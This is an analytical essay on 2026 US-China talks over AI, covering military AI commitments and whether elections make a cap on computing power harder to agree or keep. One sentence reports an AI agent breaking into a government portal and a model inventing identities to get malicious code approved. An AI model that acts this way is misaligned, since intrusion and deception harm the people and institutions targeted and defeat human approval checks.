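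The next day Bessent was more specific. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in "any military decisions that SI makes", and that SI should not be autonomous in "major military actions". The first standard would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second might apply only to the start of a campaign. Later in the interview Bessent used the narrower standard, saying that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

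Xinhua's account of the meeting does not mention the military agreement. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), which Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued the same day, includes a promise of talks on reducing nuclear risks but does not mention the military agreement either. Chinese summaries of summits leave out a great deal, so the omission does not mean that Beijing denies the agreement. But the public evidence for it comes from one American official, whose government had also announced in September that Beijing accepted the term "SI".

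It is also unclear whether the promised November round of the dialogue took place. There seems to be no public account of a separate meeting, though the two governments may count the discussion in Shenzhen as that round.

### Four predictions

If domestic politics limits an American president more than it limits Xi, the talks should have followed this pattern:

1. The two governments agree only on measures that cost the president little at home.
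2. American officials claim to be negotiating from strength.
3. Washington accompanies its concessions with tough measures.
4. Beijing is ready to go further than Washington.

The next table compares the measures they agreed on with two that were politically more important.

| Measure | Likely reaction of American voters | Could the other side check compliance? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Few objections | No | Agreed in Lima |
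| Incident channel | Few objections | Only in part | Agreed in Washington |
| Human involvement in major military action | Few objections | No | Agreed in Shenzhen, according to Bessent |
| Comparing methods of testing AI models | Few objections | Mostly | Planned |
| A common cap on computing power | Possibly favourable, since most want slower AI | In part, with inspections | Neither side has publicly proposed it |
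| Advanced chips for China | Mostly opposed | Yes | Trump allowed H200 sales without an AI agreement |

The top four rows fit the first prediction well, but the bottom two do not. Trump argued against slowing AI down even though many voters wanted to, and he allowed chip sales that most voters did not want. A president whose main worry was public opinion would probably have done the opposite. The pattern makes more sense if his main concern was Congress and the hawks in his own administration, who disliked the chip sales and would equally dislike a cap that depended on trusting China. But he overruled them on chips, so they may not have been what stopped him from agreeing to a cap.

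American officials did claim strength. In May, Bessent said that the United States could hold talks because it was ahead. After Shenzhen, he added that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The second prediction is therefore correct, but it is weak evidence about democracy because Beijing made similar claims. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told Chinese journalists that "reciprocity" meant two equally sovereign countries with no hierarchy between them. According to Asia Times, Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to its fear of falling behind, especially after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries in July. Xi does not need to win an election, but his officials and state media still took care to present the talks as a success.

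The chip restrictions are the best evidence for the third prediction. Trump was about to discuss AI safety with Xi, and he could point to a tough measure only three days old. But the timing has other possible explanations. Allegations of Chinese espionage around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, which Beijing denied, had just made chip sales much more sensitive in Washington. Bessent had also spoken of differences between his department and Commerce over chip restrictions, before playing them down, so the measures may have been a victory for one group of officials rather than a way to protect Trump.

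Washington did not prepare for Xi's September visit in this way, so the third prediction is right about one of the two summits. CBS News describes Trump as unusually warm towards Xi, and the visit produced the dialogue and the incident channel without any comparable new restriction on chips. If Trump had needed political cover, he would have needed it more in September, 40 days before the midterm elections, than in November, 16 days after them.

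Whether the fourth prediction held depends on whether one judges Chinese leaders by what they said or by what they committed to. Xi sounded more willing than Trump. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) contrasts Trump's repeated dismissal of the idea that AI could threaten humanity with Xi's insistence that AI must develop under human control. On the eve of the Shenzhen meeting, Xi urged Asia-Pacific economies to coordinate more closely on AI, according to Stan (2026) in *Xi pitches AI cooperation before the Shenzhen summit with Trump*. American officials said that the leaders' talks would focus on carrying out the previous year's trade agreement.

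But a Chinese leader can easily use the phrase "human control" because it does not require any laboratory to stop its work. Beijing often held back when it had the chance to do more. It could have sent a more technical team to Geneva without a legislature's permission, but it sent mostly diplomats, who discussed AI's risks and also used the meeting to object to American restrictions. In 2026 it published less than Washington about military AI, though a government with little to fear at home should have found it easy to publish a promise the other side had already announced. The prediction therefore fits Beijing's tone but not its commitments.

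The hawk's advantage also implies that Trump would get further with China than Biden did, and he got slightly further. Biden's talks produced one principle about nuclear weapons, while Trump's produced a dialogue, an incident channel and a broader military principle. His reputation as a hawk may have helped, but AI had also become more alarming. In 2026, for example, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government portal, and an Anthropic model invented identities to persuade people to approve malicious code. Biden might have got the same agreements if he had been in office that year.

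### Why agreements might be shallow anyway

Shallow agreements are weak evidence for premise 4 because several other explanations would also lead to them. One is that neither government wants binding limits. If someone starts out thinking that this explanation and premise 4 are equally likely, and a record of shallow agreements is 90 percent likely under either, then finding such a record leaves the odds even.

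The lack of any American proposal for a joint slowdown can help separate the two explanations, because they predict it with different probabilities. If voters were the main constraint, it would be somewhat surprising, because most of them want slower AI. If its probability is 30 percent under premise 4 and 90 percent under the other explanation, it favors the other explanation by 3 to 1. If the constraint is Congress and hawkish officials, the lack of a proposal is less surprising, and raising its probability under premise 4 to 70 percent reduces the ratio to 9 to 7. These numbers are invented, but they show that the strength of the evidence against premise 4 depends on which American audience the premise is about.

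#### Neither government wants binding limits

Each government has said that restraint would benefit the other. According to ChinaTechNews' account of the September agreement, Trump had called fears of AI destroying humanity a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage in the race. Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed a proposal to slow down as "fearmongering" meant to help the United States.

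The best evidence against this explanation would be a proposal that a leader wanted but dropped for fear of the reaction at home. No draft text, leaked memo or official's memoir has revealed one, but historians may still find one. Kennedy's advisers hid the missile trade with Khrushchev for more than 25 years. Presidents also tend not to propose deals they expect Congress to reject, so the lack of a failed treaty does not prove that Congress would have approved one.

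Another test is what leaders do when voters can no longer punish them. Biden met Xi in Lima after his party had lost the presidential election, and Trump met Xi in Shenzhen after the midterms. Neither accepted a limit on AI development. Biden had only two months left to negotiate one, and the Nvidia affair made November a bad time for Trump to appear generous to China. Even so, the two cases suggest that voters were not the only obstacle.

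#### Nobody could verify compliance

The difficulty of checking compliance does not appear to be the main obstacle to agreement, because the two governments have mostly agreed on measures they cannot check and avoided ones they could. They adopted the principles that humans should stay in charge of nuclear weapons and of military operations. Neither government can see whether the other follows them. The incident channel is also hard to check, because a country that receives no warning cannot tell whether there was no incident or the other side concealed one.

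The two governments may have accepted these promises because breaking them would do the other side little immediate harm. Verification would matter much more for a cap on computing power, since a country that cheated could gain a large advantage. A serious offer of a cap with inspections would be the most useful evidence of what prevents an agreement, but neither government has publicly made one. If a government rejected such an offer because inspectors might miss hidden chips, the obstacle would be verification. It would be domestic politics if American officials thought the inspections good enough but the Senate still refused.

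This explanation is also hard to separate from domestic politics, because doubts about compliance give a treaty's opponents at home their best argument.

#### The stronger side has less to gain

Trump gave this reason when he said that guardrails might make the United States lose its lead. It would apply whether or not American leaders faced elections. It could be separated from premise 4 by checking whether Washington's position changes as the gap narrows while its domestic politics stay the same. There are faint signs that it does. Berkowitz observes that Trump had treated beating China as the top priority in AI, but that the September agreement acknowledged China as a serious competitor. If Chinese models caught up and Trump then became interested in a cap, it would look as though he had refused earlier because the United States was ahead.

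In rare earth minerals, by contrast, China has the stronger position. It controls roughly 70 percent of the world's supply, according to the China Focus essay, and imposed export controls in 2025. It has since been willing to suspend some of these controls, but not to give up the power to reimpose them. Xi does not face a Senate or an election, yet he has guarded this advantage much as Trump guards the American lead in AI. This is only one comparison, and trade controls are not the same as limits on a dangerous technology, but it suggests that a country's position in a race can matter more than its political system.

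#### Beijing wanted relief on chips

In this account, China held back because it wanted looser export controls before accepting any limits. The Geneva talks fit this account fairly well, because the Chinese side complained there about American restrictions. The later meetings fit it less well. In September 2026 Beijing accepted the dialogue and the incident channel without a public promise on chips, and in November Xi welcomed Trump and called for more coordination on AI only days after Washington had tightened its restrictions. Bessent also spoke of a "paucity of orders" for the H200, so Beijing was not buying all the chips it could get.

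Beijing may still have been keeping its more valuable concessions in reserve. It gives up nothing by holding a dialogue, so it would not need chips in return, and the H200 is not Nvidia's best chip. A Chinese offer to accept a cap if the export controls were relaxed would decide the question, but there is no public record of one. If Trump refused such an offer because Congress would revolt, both this explanation and premise 4 would be partly right. If he refused because he wanted to keep the American lead, his refusal would not support premise 4.

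### The next meeting, in Miami

Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, when the United States hosts the G20 summit of large economies in Miami. In *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'*, Patrick (2026) reported in July that Washington had cut back the summit's agenda and saw the event partly as a setting for the two leaders to meet. The main unfinished business from Shenzhen is trade. According to Lawder and Chiacu, the leaders still have to agree on tariff cuts for about $30 billion of goods in each direction and on the future of a tariff truce. They have also agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", which could include AI, but neither government has announced that it will.

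The timing of the meeting makes it a good test of premise 4. Trump cannot run for president again, the next federal elections are almost two years away, and Republicans control Congress until January. If he still refuses any limit on AI, fear of voters will be a poor explanation. If he accepts one and Congress then blocks it, that will be the first direct evidence for the premise from the AI talks.

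## How long AI agreements can last

If Trump accepted a limit on AI in Miami, he would have about two years to carry it out before a new president could drop it. According to premise 5, deals made under these conditions will be shallow, meaning they require little, or short-lived. An agreement is seldom both, because a shallow one can last for decades when nobody gains much by leaving it.

### Why elected leaders might keep their word

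Several political scientists argue that elections make democracies more reliable partners, even though they regularly bring in leaders who never agreed to the deals they inherit. McGillivray and Smith, in *Trust and Cooperation Through Agent-specific Punishments*, suppose that when a leader cheats, other countries stop cooperating until someone else takes over. Citizens who can easily replace their leader then have a reason to do so, and a leader who expects this is less likely to cheat.

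The payoffs in their article can describe a cap on computing power. Each country gets 3 a year while both keep to the cap and 2 a year if neither does. A country that cheats while the other complies gets 4 for that year. A leader whom nobody can remove gains 1 by cheating now but loses 1 in every later year, and so will comply only if next year matters at least half as much as this year. Now suppose a leader would lose an office worth 3 a year by cheating. That leader will comply even if next year matters only a quarter as much.

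However, citizens have to find out about the cheating and mind it. Americans who disliked the cap might reward a president for breaking it. Trump also cannot run again, so voters could punish only his party.

Mansfield, Milner and Rosendorff argue in *Why Democracies Cooperate More* (2002) that trade agreements help voters judge their leaders. Voters often cannot tell whether prices rose because of bad luck or because their government raised tariffs to please an industry. If the government has signed a trade agreement, other members will complain publicly when it breaks the rules. This helps an honest leader who faces elections, because voters are reassured when no one complains. Mansfield and colleagues find that since the Second World War, democracies have been about twice as likely as autocracies to form preferential trade agreements, in which countries lower tariffs for one another. Pairs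 of democracies have been about four times as likely to do so as pairs of autocracies.

These figures cover the signing of agreements, not compliance with them, and a breach can provoke a reaction only if somebody detects it. *Domestic institutions and the credibility of international commitment* (2009), which compares Japan and the United States, argues that domestic politics affects how well foreigners can monitor a country. An American company that exceeded a cap might face a whistle-blower, a lawsuit or a congressional hearing. A Chinese company would have much less to fear from any of these, so the risk of exposure would deter American breaches more than Chinese ones.

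Lisa Martin's *Democratic Commitments* (2000) argues for involving legislatures. Requiring their approval makes a deal harder to sign, but it can also make the deal harder to break. A president who needs legislators' votes has to find out early what they will accept, and the foreign government can watch. Deals without enough support therefore tend to fail before anyone relies on them. Legislators who approve a deal are on record supporting it, and they often control the money and laws needed to carry it out.

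Military alliances provide some evidence on whether democracies keep their promises. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) studied 304 alliances between pairs of countries, formed from 1816 to 1989. About a third ended because a member broke them, and a quarter because the members negotiated a replacement. The risk of a violation was 55 percent lower when the members were democracies. *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) found that nondemocracies were more likely to end alliances early when a leader with a different base of supporters came to power, but democracies were not.

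This is good evidence against the idea that elections make agreements short-lived. But allies usually want each other to succeed, while a cap on AI would bind two rivals. The second study also ends in 2001, and American politics has become more polarised since then.

The United States and China may also find it harder to cooperate because one is a democracy and the other an autocracy. Leeds (1999), in *Domestic Political Institutions, Credible Commitments, and International Cooperation*, found that two democracies, or two autocracies, cooperate more readily than a democracy and an autocracy do. Chyzh (2014), in *Can you trust a dictator*, found that most kinds of autocracy were about as reliable as democracies. The exception was the "boss" regime, which China under Xi increasingly resembles. Bosses were more likely than democracies to sign agreements and less likely to comply with them. Governments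 of every type were also less likely to comply when their partner was a boss. If this applies to AI, Beijing would be more likely than Washington to sign an agreement, and each would have reason to doubt that the other would comply.

### The Iran nuclear deal

The best-known case against American reliability is the Iran nuclear deal, which American politicians threatened to undo before it was even concluded. On 9 March 2015, while Iran was negotiating limits on its nuclear programme with the United States and five other powers, 47 Republican senators published an open letter to Iran's leaders, organised by Senator Tom Cotton. They wrote that a deal without congressional approval would be only an executive agreement, which the next president could revoke "with the stroke of a pen".

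In July 2015, Iran agreed to cut its stock of enriched uranium by 98 percent, remove about two-thirds of its centrifuges and admit inspectors in return for relief from sanctions. President Barack Obama did not submit the deal as a treaty. Under a law Congress had passed to review the deal, opponents could block it only by passing a resolution of disapproval, probably over a veto. In September, 58 senators voted to move the resolution forward, two fewer than they needed. The House voted 269 to 162 against approving the deal. The deal took effect even though most members of both houses opposed it.

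Donald Trump campaigned against the Iran nuclear deal in 2016. International inspectors repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to its main limits, but he withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018 and restored sanctions. Iran stayed within the limits for about another year and then began to exceed them. Joe Biden tried to revive the deal as president but failed.

The letter's prediction came true partly because its signers helped bring it about. They told Tehran that a Republican president would feel no obligation to the deal, and Republicans then voted against it. When Trump withdrew from the deal, hardly anyone in his party had to explain a change of mind. The alliances that survived changes of government in the study by Leeds and colleagues may have had more support across parties. If so, an AI agreement is at greater risk from one party's united opposition than from elections themselves.

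Iran also made concessions that were hard to reverse, shipping uranium abroad and dismantling equipment, while an American president could restore sanctions with a signature. Chinese strategists who doubt American promises can cite the nuclear deal as a case in which the weaker side complied, inspectors confirmed it, and the stronger side left anyway.

### Treaties and executive agreements

A Senate vote might have protected the Iran deal. Executive agreements avoid that vote. Some rest on the president's own powers, but Congress authorizes most of the others through an ordinary law, usually before talks begin. According to the Congressional Research Service (2015), many treaties and executive agreements also need further legislation before American courts can enforce them. The Iran deal was legally weaker still, because it was a political arrangement that did not bind the United States in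 law.

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko compared how long treaties and executive agreements last, using 7,966 American agreements in force between 1982 and 2012. After accounting for the subject, the president, the partner country and the president's support in Congress, Nyarko estimated that a typical treaty had a 15 percent chance of ending during the period, compared with 50 percent for a similar executive agreement. Nyarko's explanation is that a president who goes to the trouble of winning two-thirds of the Senate probably means to keep the promise. The difference was slightly larger when presidents had less support in the Senate, as one would expect if this explanation is right, but Nyarko treats that result as preliminary.

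In *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, Koremenos (2019) objects that many of the agreements ended because the governments that made them wanted them to. Between 1957 and 1967, for example, the United States and Taiwan made four short agreements on farm exports, each replacing the last with new goods and quantities. Nyarko counts each replacement as the end of an agreement, although the two governments went on cooperating. In a sample of 76 American agreements, Koremenos found that executive agreements were much more likely than treaties to have a planned end date.

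Leeds and Savun avoided this problem by separating violations from planned endings and renegotiations. They found that formally ratified alliances were less likely to be renegotiated than alliances made by simpler methods, but no less likely to end in a violation. This suggests that ratification may prevent less cheating than the gap between 15 and 50 percent implies, though it does not refute Nyarko's finding, because the alliances they studied involved many countries and an earlier period. Only 1 percent of the defence agreements in Nyarko's data were treaties, which leaves few good comparisons for a treaty on AI.

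Senate approval does not stop a president from leaving a treaty. Trump left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019, citing Russian violations, although the Senate had approved it by 93 votes to 5. Cohen (2019), in *Introduction to the Symposium on Julian Nyarko*, lists this among the withdrawals that the Trump administration made or threatened, which covered agreements of every legal form. Cohen also notes that executive agreements approved by Congress after the negotiations may last about as long as treaties. A president who could not find 67 senators to support an AI treaty might therefore get much of the same protection from ordinary majorities in both houses, though opponents in the Senate can usually insist on 60 votes.

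Suppose that each change of president brings a 30 percent chance that the United States leaves an AI agreement. The agreement then has a 49 percent chance of surviving two changes (0.7 × 0.7). If approval by Congress halved the risk at each change to 15 percent, the chance of surviving both would rise to about 72 percent (0.85 × 0.85).

| Chance of exit at each change | Survives one change | Survives two | Survives three |
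|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 70% | 49% | 34% |
| 15% | 85% | 72% | 61% |

The risk that an agreement will end after a change of president varies greatly. The United States and China signed an agreement on science and technology in 1979, and it survived seven such changes before the two governments renewed it again in December 2024. If each change had carried a 30 percent risk, the agreement would have had only an 8 percent chance of lasting that long. For most of that time few voters had heard of it, and it required little of either side. The Iran deal was famous, and leaving it was a Republican campaign promise. A cap on computing power would probably attract at least as much attention as that deal did.

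### How reliable Beijing would be

In 2015, China made a pledge that resembles the AI commitments of 2026. At the White House on 25 September, Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. They also set up a hotline and regular talks on cybercrime. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with hacking the year before and was preparing sanctions when Xi arrived.

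Chinese hacking of American companies did fall, but the security firm FireEye reported in 2016 that the decline had started in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. The criminal charges may have helped, and so may Xi's reorganisation of the army, which had run many of the hacking units. Some hackers may also have become harder to detect. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond the bounds of the agreement. A month later American prosecutors charged two hackers whom they linked to China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

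The pledge's wording made the dispute hard to settle. It banned stealing a company's secrets for commercial advantage but not for military purposes, so an investigator who traced a theft to Beijing would still have to prove the motive. A promise of human involvement in military decisions would be at least as hard to check.

Xi made the 2015 pledge and was still in power when American officials accused China of breaking it, so having the same leader did not guarantee the same policy. By late 2018 Washington had put tariffs on about half of its imports from China, and a country already being punished has less to lose by breaking a promise. This may explain why China would break the pledge, but it may also never have stopped stealing secrets, or may have resumed for other reasons.

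Xi's succession is a different risk, because an AI agreement meant to last ten years would very likely have to survive his departure. He is 73, and a full fourth term would last until 2032, when he would be 79. Al Majalla expects the next Party Congress, in autumn 2027, to force him to choose a successor, which he has so far refused to do.

American election dates are public, and Chinese leaders can read what each candidate says about an agreement. Nobody outside the Chinese leadership knows when Xi will leave office, who will succeed him or what that person thinks of a cap on AI. Alliance research by Leeds and colleagues also suggests that a new leader with different supporters puts an agreement at greater risk in a nondemocracy than in a democracy. China may well be a steadier partner than the United States while Xi is in power, but less predictable after he leaves.

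Naming a successor would reduce the uncertainty only a little, because Xi could still change his mind. If he involved other senior leaders in approving an AI agreement, more people would have a stake in keeping it. But he would also have to give them a say, which he does not currently have to give anyone.

### What the existing commitments would cost to leave

Raustiala distinguishes international agreements by whether they are legally binding, how much they require governments to change, and whether they provide a way to check compliance. The AI commitments made since 2024 score low on all three. Xi's September visit to Washington ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). The table gives only the apparent legal form of each commitment because neither government has published a binding text.

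| Commitment | Legal form | Cost of leaving | Would the other side notice a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use | Joint political statement | Embarrassment | Probably not |
| AI dialogue | Parallel announcements | Lost contact with the other side's experts | Yes, if meetings stopped |
| Incident channel | Parallel announcements | Fewer warnings in a crisis | Only if it learned of an incident another way |
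| Human involvement in major military action | Leaders' understanding, reported by Bessent | Very little | Probably not |

China's purchases of American H200 chips involve no promise about AI safety, but they show how ending an arrangement can have greater consequences. If the US government withdrew the export licences, Nvidia would lose revenue and Chinese buyers would notice at once.

All four commitments could easily outlast Trump. A new president has little reason to announce that AI should control nuclear weapons, and answering a telephone takes almost no effort. Koremenos makes a similar point about an international convention against racial discrimination. The convention has no end date and has stayed in force, but it has required less change from the United States than the temporary coffee agreements the country joined. The four commitments are shallow, which fits the first half of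 premise 5, but their shallowness makes them more likely to last.

AI agreements could also end gradually without any government withdrawing. A government might send junior officials to the dialogue, or interpret "incident" so narrowly that it never has to report one. The other side would struggle to say when the commitment had ended.

### Designing an agreement to last

A cap on computing power would need far more protection, and elections may not be the largest threat to it. Leeds and Savun found that when either ally's share of world power had changed by more than 10 percent, the risk of the alliance ending early rose by 88 percent. Power in AI can shift faster than shares of world power do. If capabilities kept doubling every four months, as Chris McGuire describes, models would become about 4,000 times as capable in one presidential term, and a limit that made sense in 2026 could be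 meaningless by 2030.

Suppose that in each four-year term the United States has a 30 percent chance of leaving an agreement, China has a 10 percent chance of leaving, and new technology has a 50 percent chance of making the text useless. The agreement then has about a 10 percent chance of lasting two terms. Halving the American risk would raise this to about 15 percent, while halving the technical risk would raise it to about 22 percent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how an agreement designed only to survive American elections could still fail quickly.

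| Design choice | American election | Chinese reversal | Technical change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed term with renewal | Depends on the date | Little protection | Strong |
| Legislation | Strong | None | Weak, unless an agency can update the limits |
| Staged reciprocity | Some | Some, by limiting losses | Some |
| Verification | Little | Strong against secret cheating | Weak, unless methods keep up |
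| Routine technical contact | Some | Some | Strong |
| Costs for leaving | Some | Some | None |

#### Fixed terms and renewal

The International Coffee Agreement of 1962 shows why a temporary deal can support lasting cooperation. It set export quotas to keep coffee prices stable. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while African producers expected to grow and wanted flexibility. According to Koremenos, they could agree only because they would renegotiate the quotas later. They renegotiated them in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2 percent under the first agreement to 30.8 percent under the last.

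China's position is rather like that of the African producers. It is unlikely to accept second place permanently, but it might accept a lower position for three years if it could then bargain again. In this case, a short term followed by renegotiation both makes an agreement easier to sign and reduces the temptation to cheat.

The expiry date matters, though. A two-year agreement signed in December 2026 would expire in December 2028, between a US presidential election and the inauguration. New START, the 2010 nuclear treaty, nearly expired just after a change of president. Its first ten years were due to end on 5 February 2021, and Biden, two weeks into his presidency, extended it two days before the deadline. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

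An AI agreement could avoid renewal deadlines by continuing unless one side objected, and experts could revise its technical limits every year. Members of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer, can already tighten limits on the chemicals it covers without ratifying each change. US senators might hesitate to let a committee that included Chinese officials change an AI agreement's limits in the same way.

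#### Laws that outlast a president

A president could avoid a fight in Congress by making an AI agreement through executive action, but the agreement would also be easier to abandon, as the Iran deal was. A law that capped the computing power of American companies would remain in force until Congress repealed it, though a new president who disliked the cap could enforce it weakly. Congress can also make it harder to withdraw from an agreement. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or a new law.

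Laws are slow to change, which would be a problem if one set a precise limit on computing power. Congress could instead require a cap by law and let an agency set the number. But companies would then lobby the agency, and a hostile president could appoint someone to raise the number until the cap no longer mattered. No American law would protect the agreement if the Chinese government reversed its position.

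#### Stages and inspections

The Iran deal suggests that each stage should require concessions that are about equally hard to undo. If China paused the training of its largest models in return for chip licences, Washington could cancel future licences in a day, but Chinese laboratories could not recover the lost months. But once the chips had arrived, China could keep them and resume training. Matching small shipments to short pauses would reduce what either side could lose. Stages also make an agreement easier to sign, because the painful steps come later. That delay can also weaken the agreement, because a new president could stop at an early stage and still claim to have broken nothing.

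Inspections protect an agreement mainly against secret cheating, which the R Street Institute distinguishes from open withdrawal. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was complying with its nuclear deal, but the United States withdrew anyway. Koremenos adds that monitoring can discourage cheating even without formal punishment, because each side can respond when the other breaks the rules. This works only if the rules are clear. Vague wording may help leaders win support for a deal at home, but it makes compliance harder to check, since deciding whether a human was "involved" is harder than counting chips.

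#### Technical contact and costs for leaving

Regular meetings between technical experts could keep the limits up to date and give both governments people who understand how the agreement works. The 1979 science agreement suggests that such contact can survive many elections, but also that politics can narrow it. After long criticism in Congress, the two governments renewed the agreement in 2024 only for basic research, leaving out critical and emerging technologies. Experts can also meet for years without restraining either government, and a leader in either country can order them to stop.

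Governments can make an AI agreement harder to leave by linking it to other benefits. Leeds and Savun found that alliances with promises on non-military matters had a 62 percent lower risk of violation. An AI agreement might include tariff cuts that would end if either side left. The cuts would win the agreement more support at home, but, as with soybean purchases, a trade dispute could then end the agreement.

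Threats of new tariffs may be less useful for enforcing an AI agreement than they look. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law Trump had used for many of his tariffs did not authorise them. According to Al Majalla, the average American tariff on Chinese goods fell from 36.8 to 29.7 percent. The tariff Trump introduced in response could not single out China and would expire after 150 days unless Congress extended it. Congress may have to write the punishment for cheating on an AI agreement into law for Beijing to believe in it.

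A long notice period is an easier way to discourage withdrawal. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles required six months' notice. An AI agreement might need a year, because a government could otherwise announce its exit shortly before starting a large training run and be far ahead before the other side responded. But a president who fears Chinese cheating will want to be able to leave quickly, and senators may demand this before voting for the agreement. The agreement could require a year's notice for withdrawal but allow either side to suspend its obligations at once if inspectors find a serious breach.

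A president could also begin with an executive agreement and ask Congress to turn it into law after the first year of inspections. This would postpone the hardest vote until legislators had some evidence that China was complying. If Trump signed early in 2027, Congress could vote in 2028, before he left office. But if the vote failed, his successor would inherit an agreement that Congress had already rejected.
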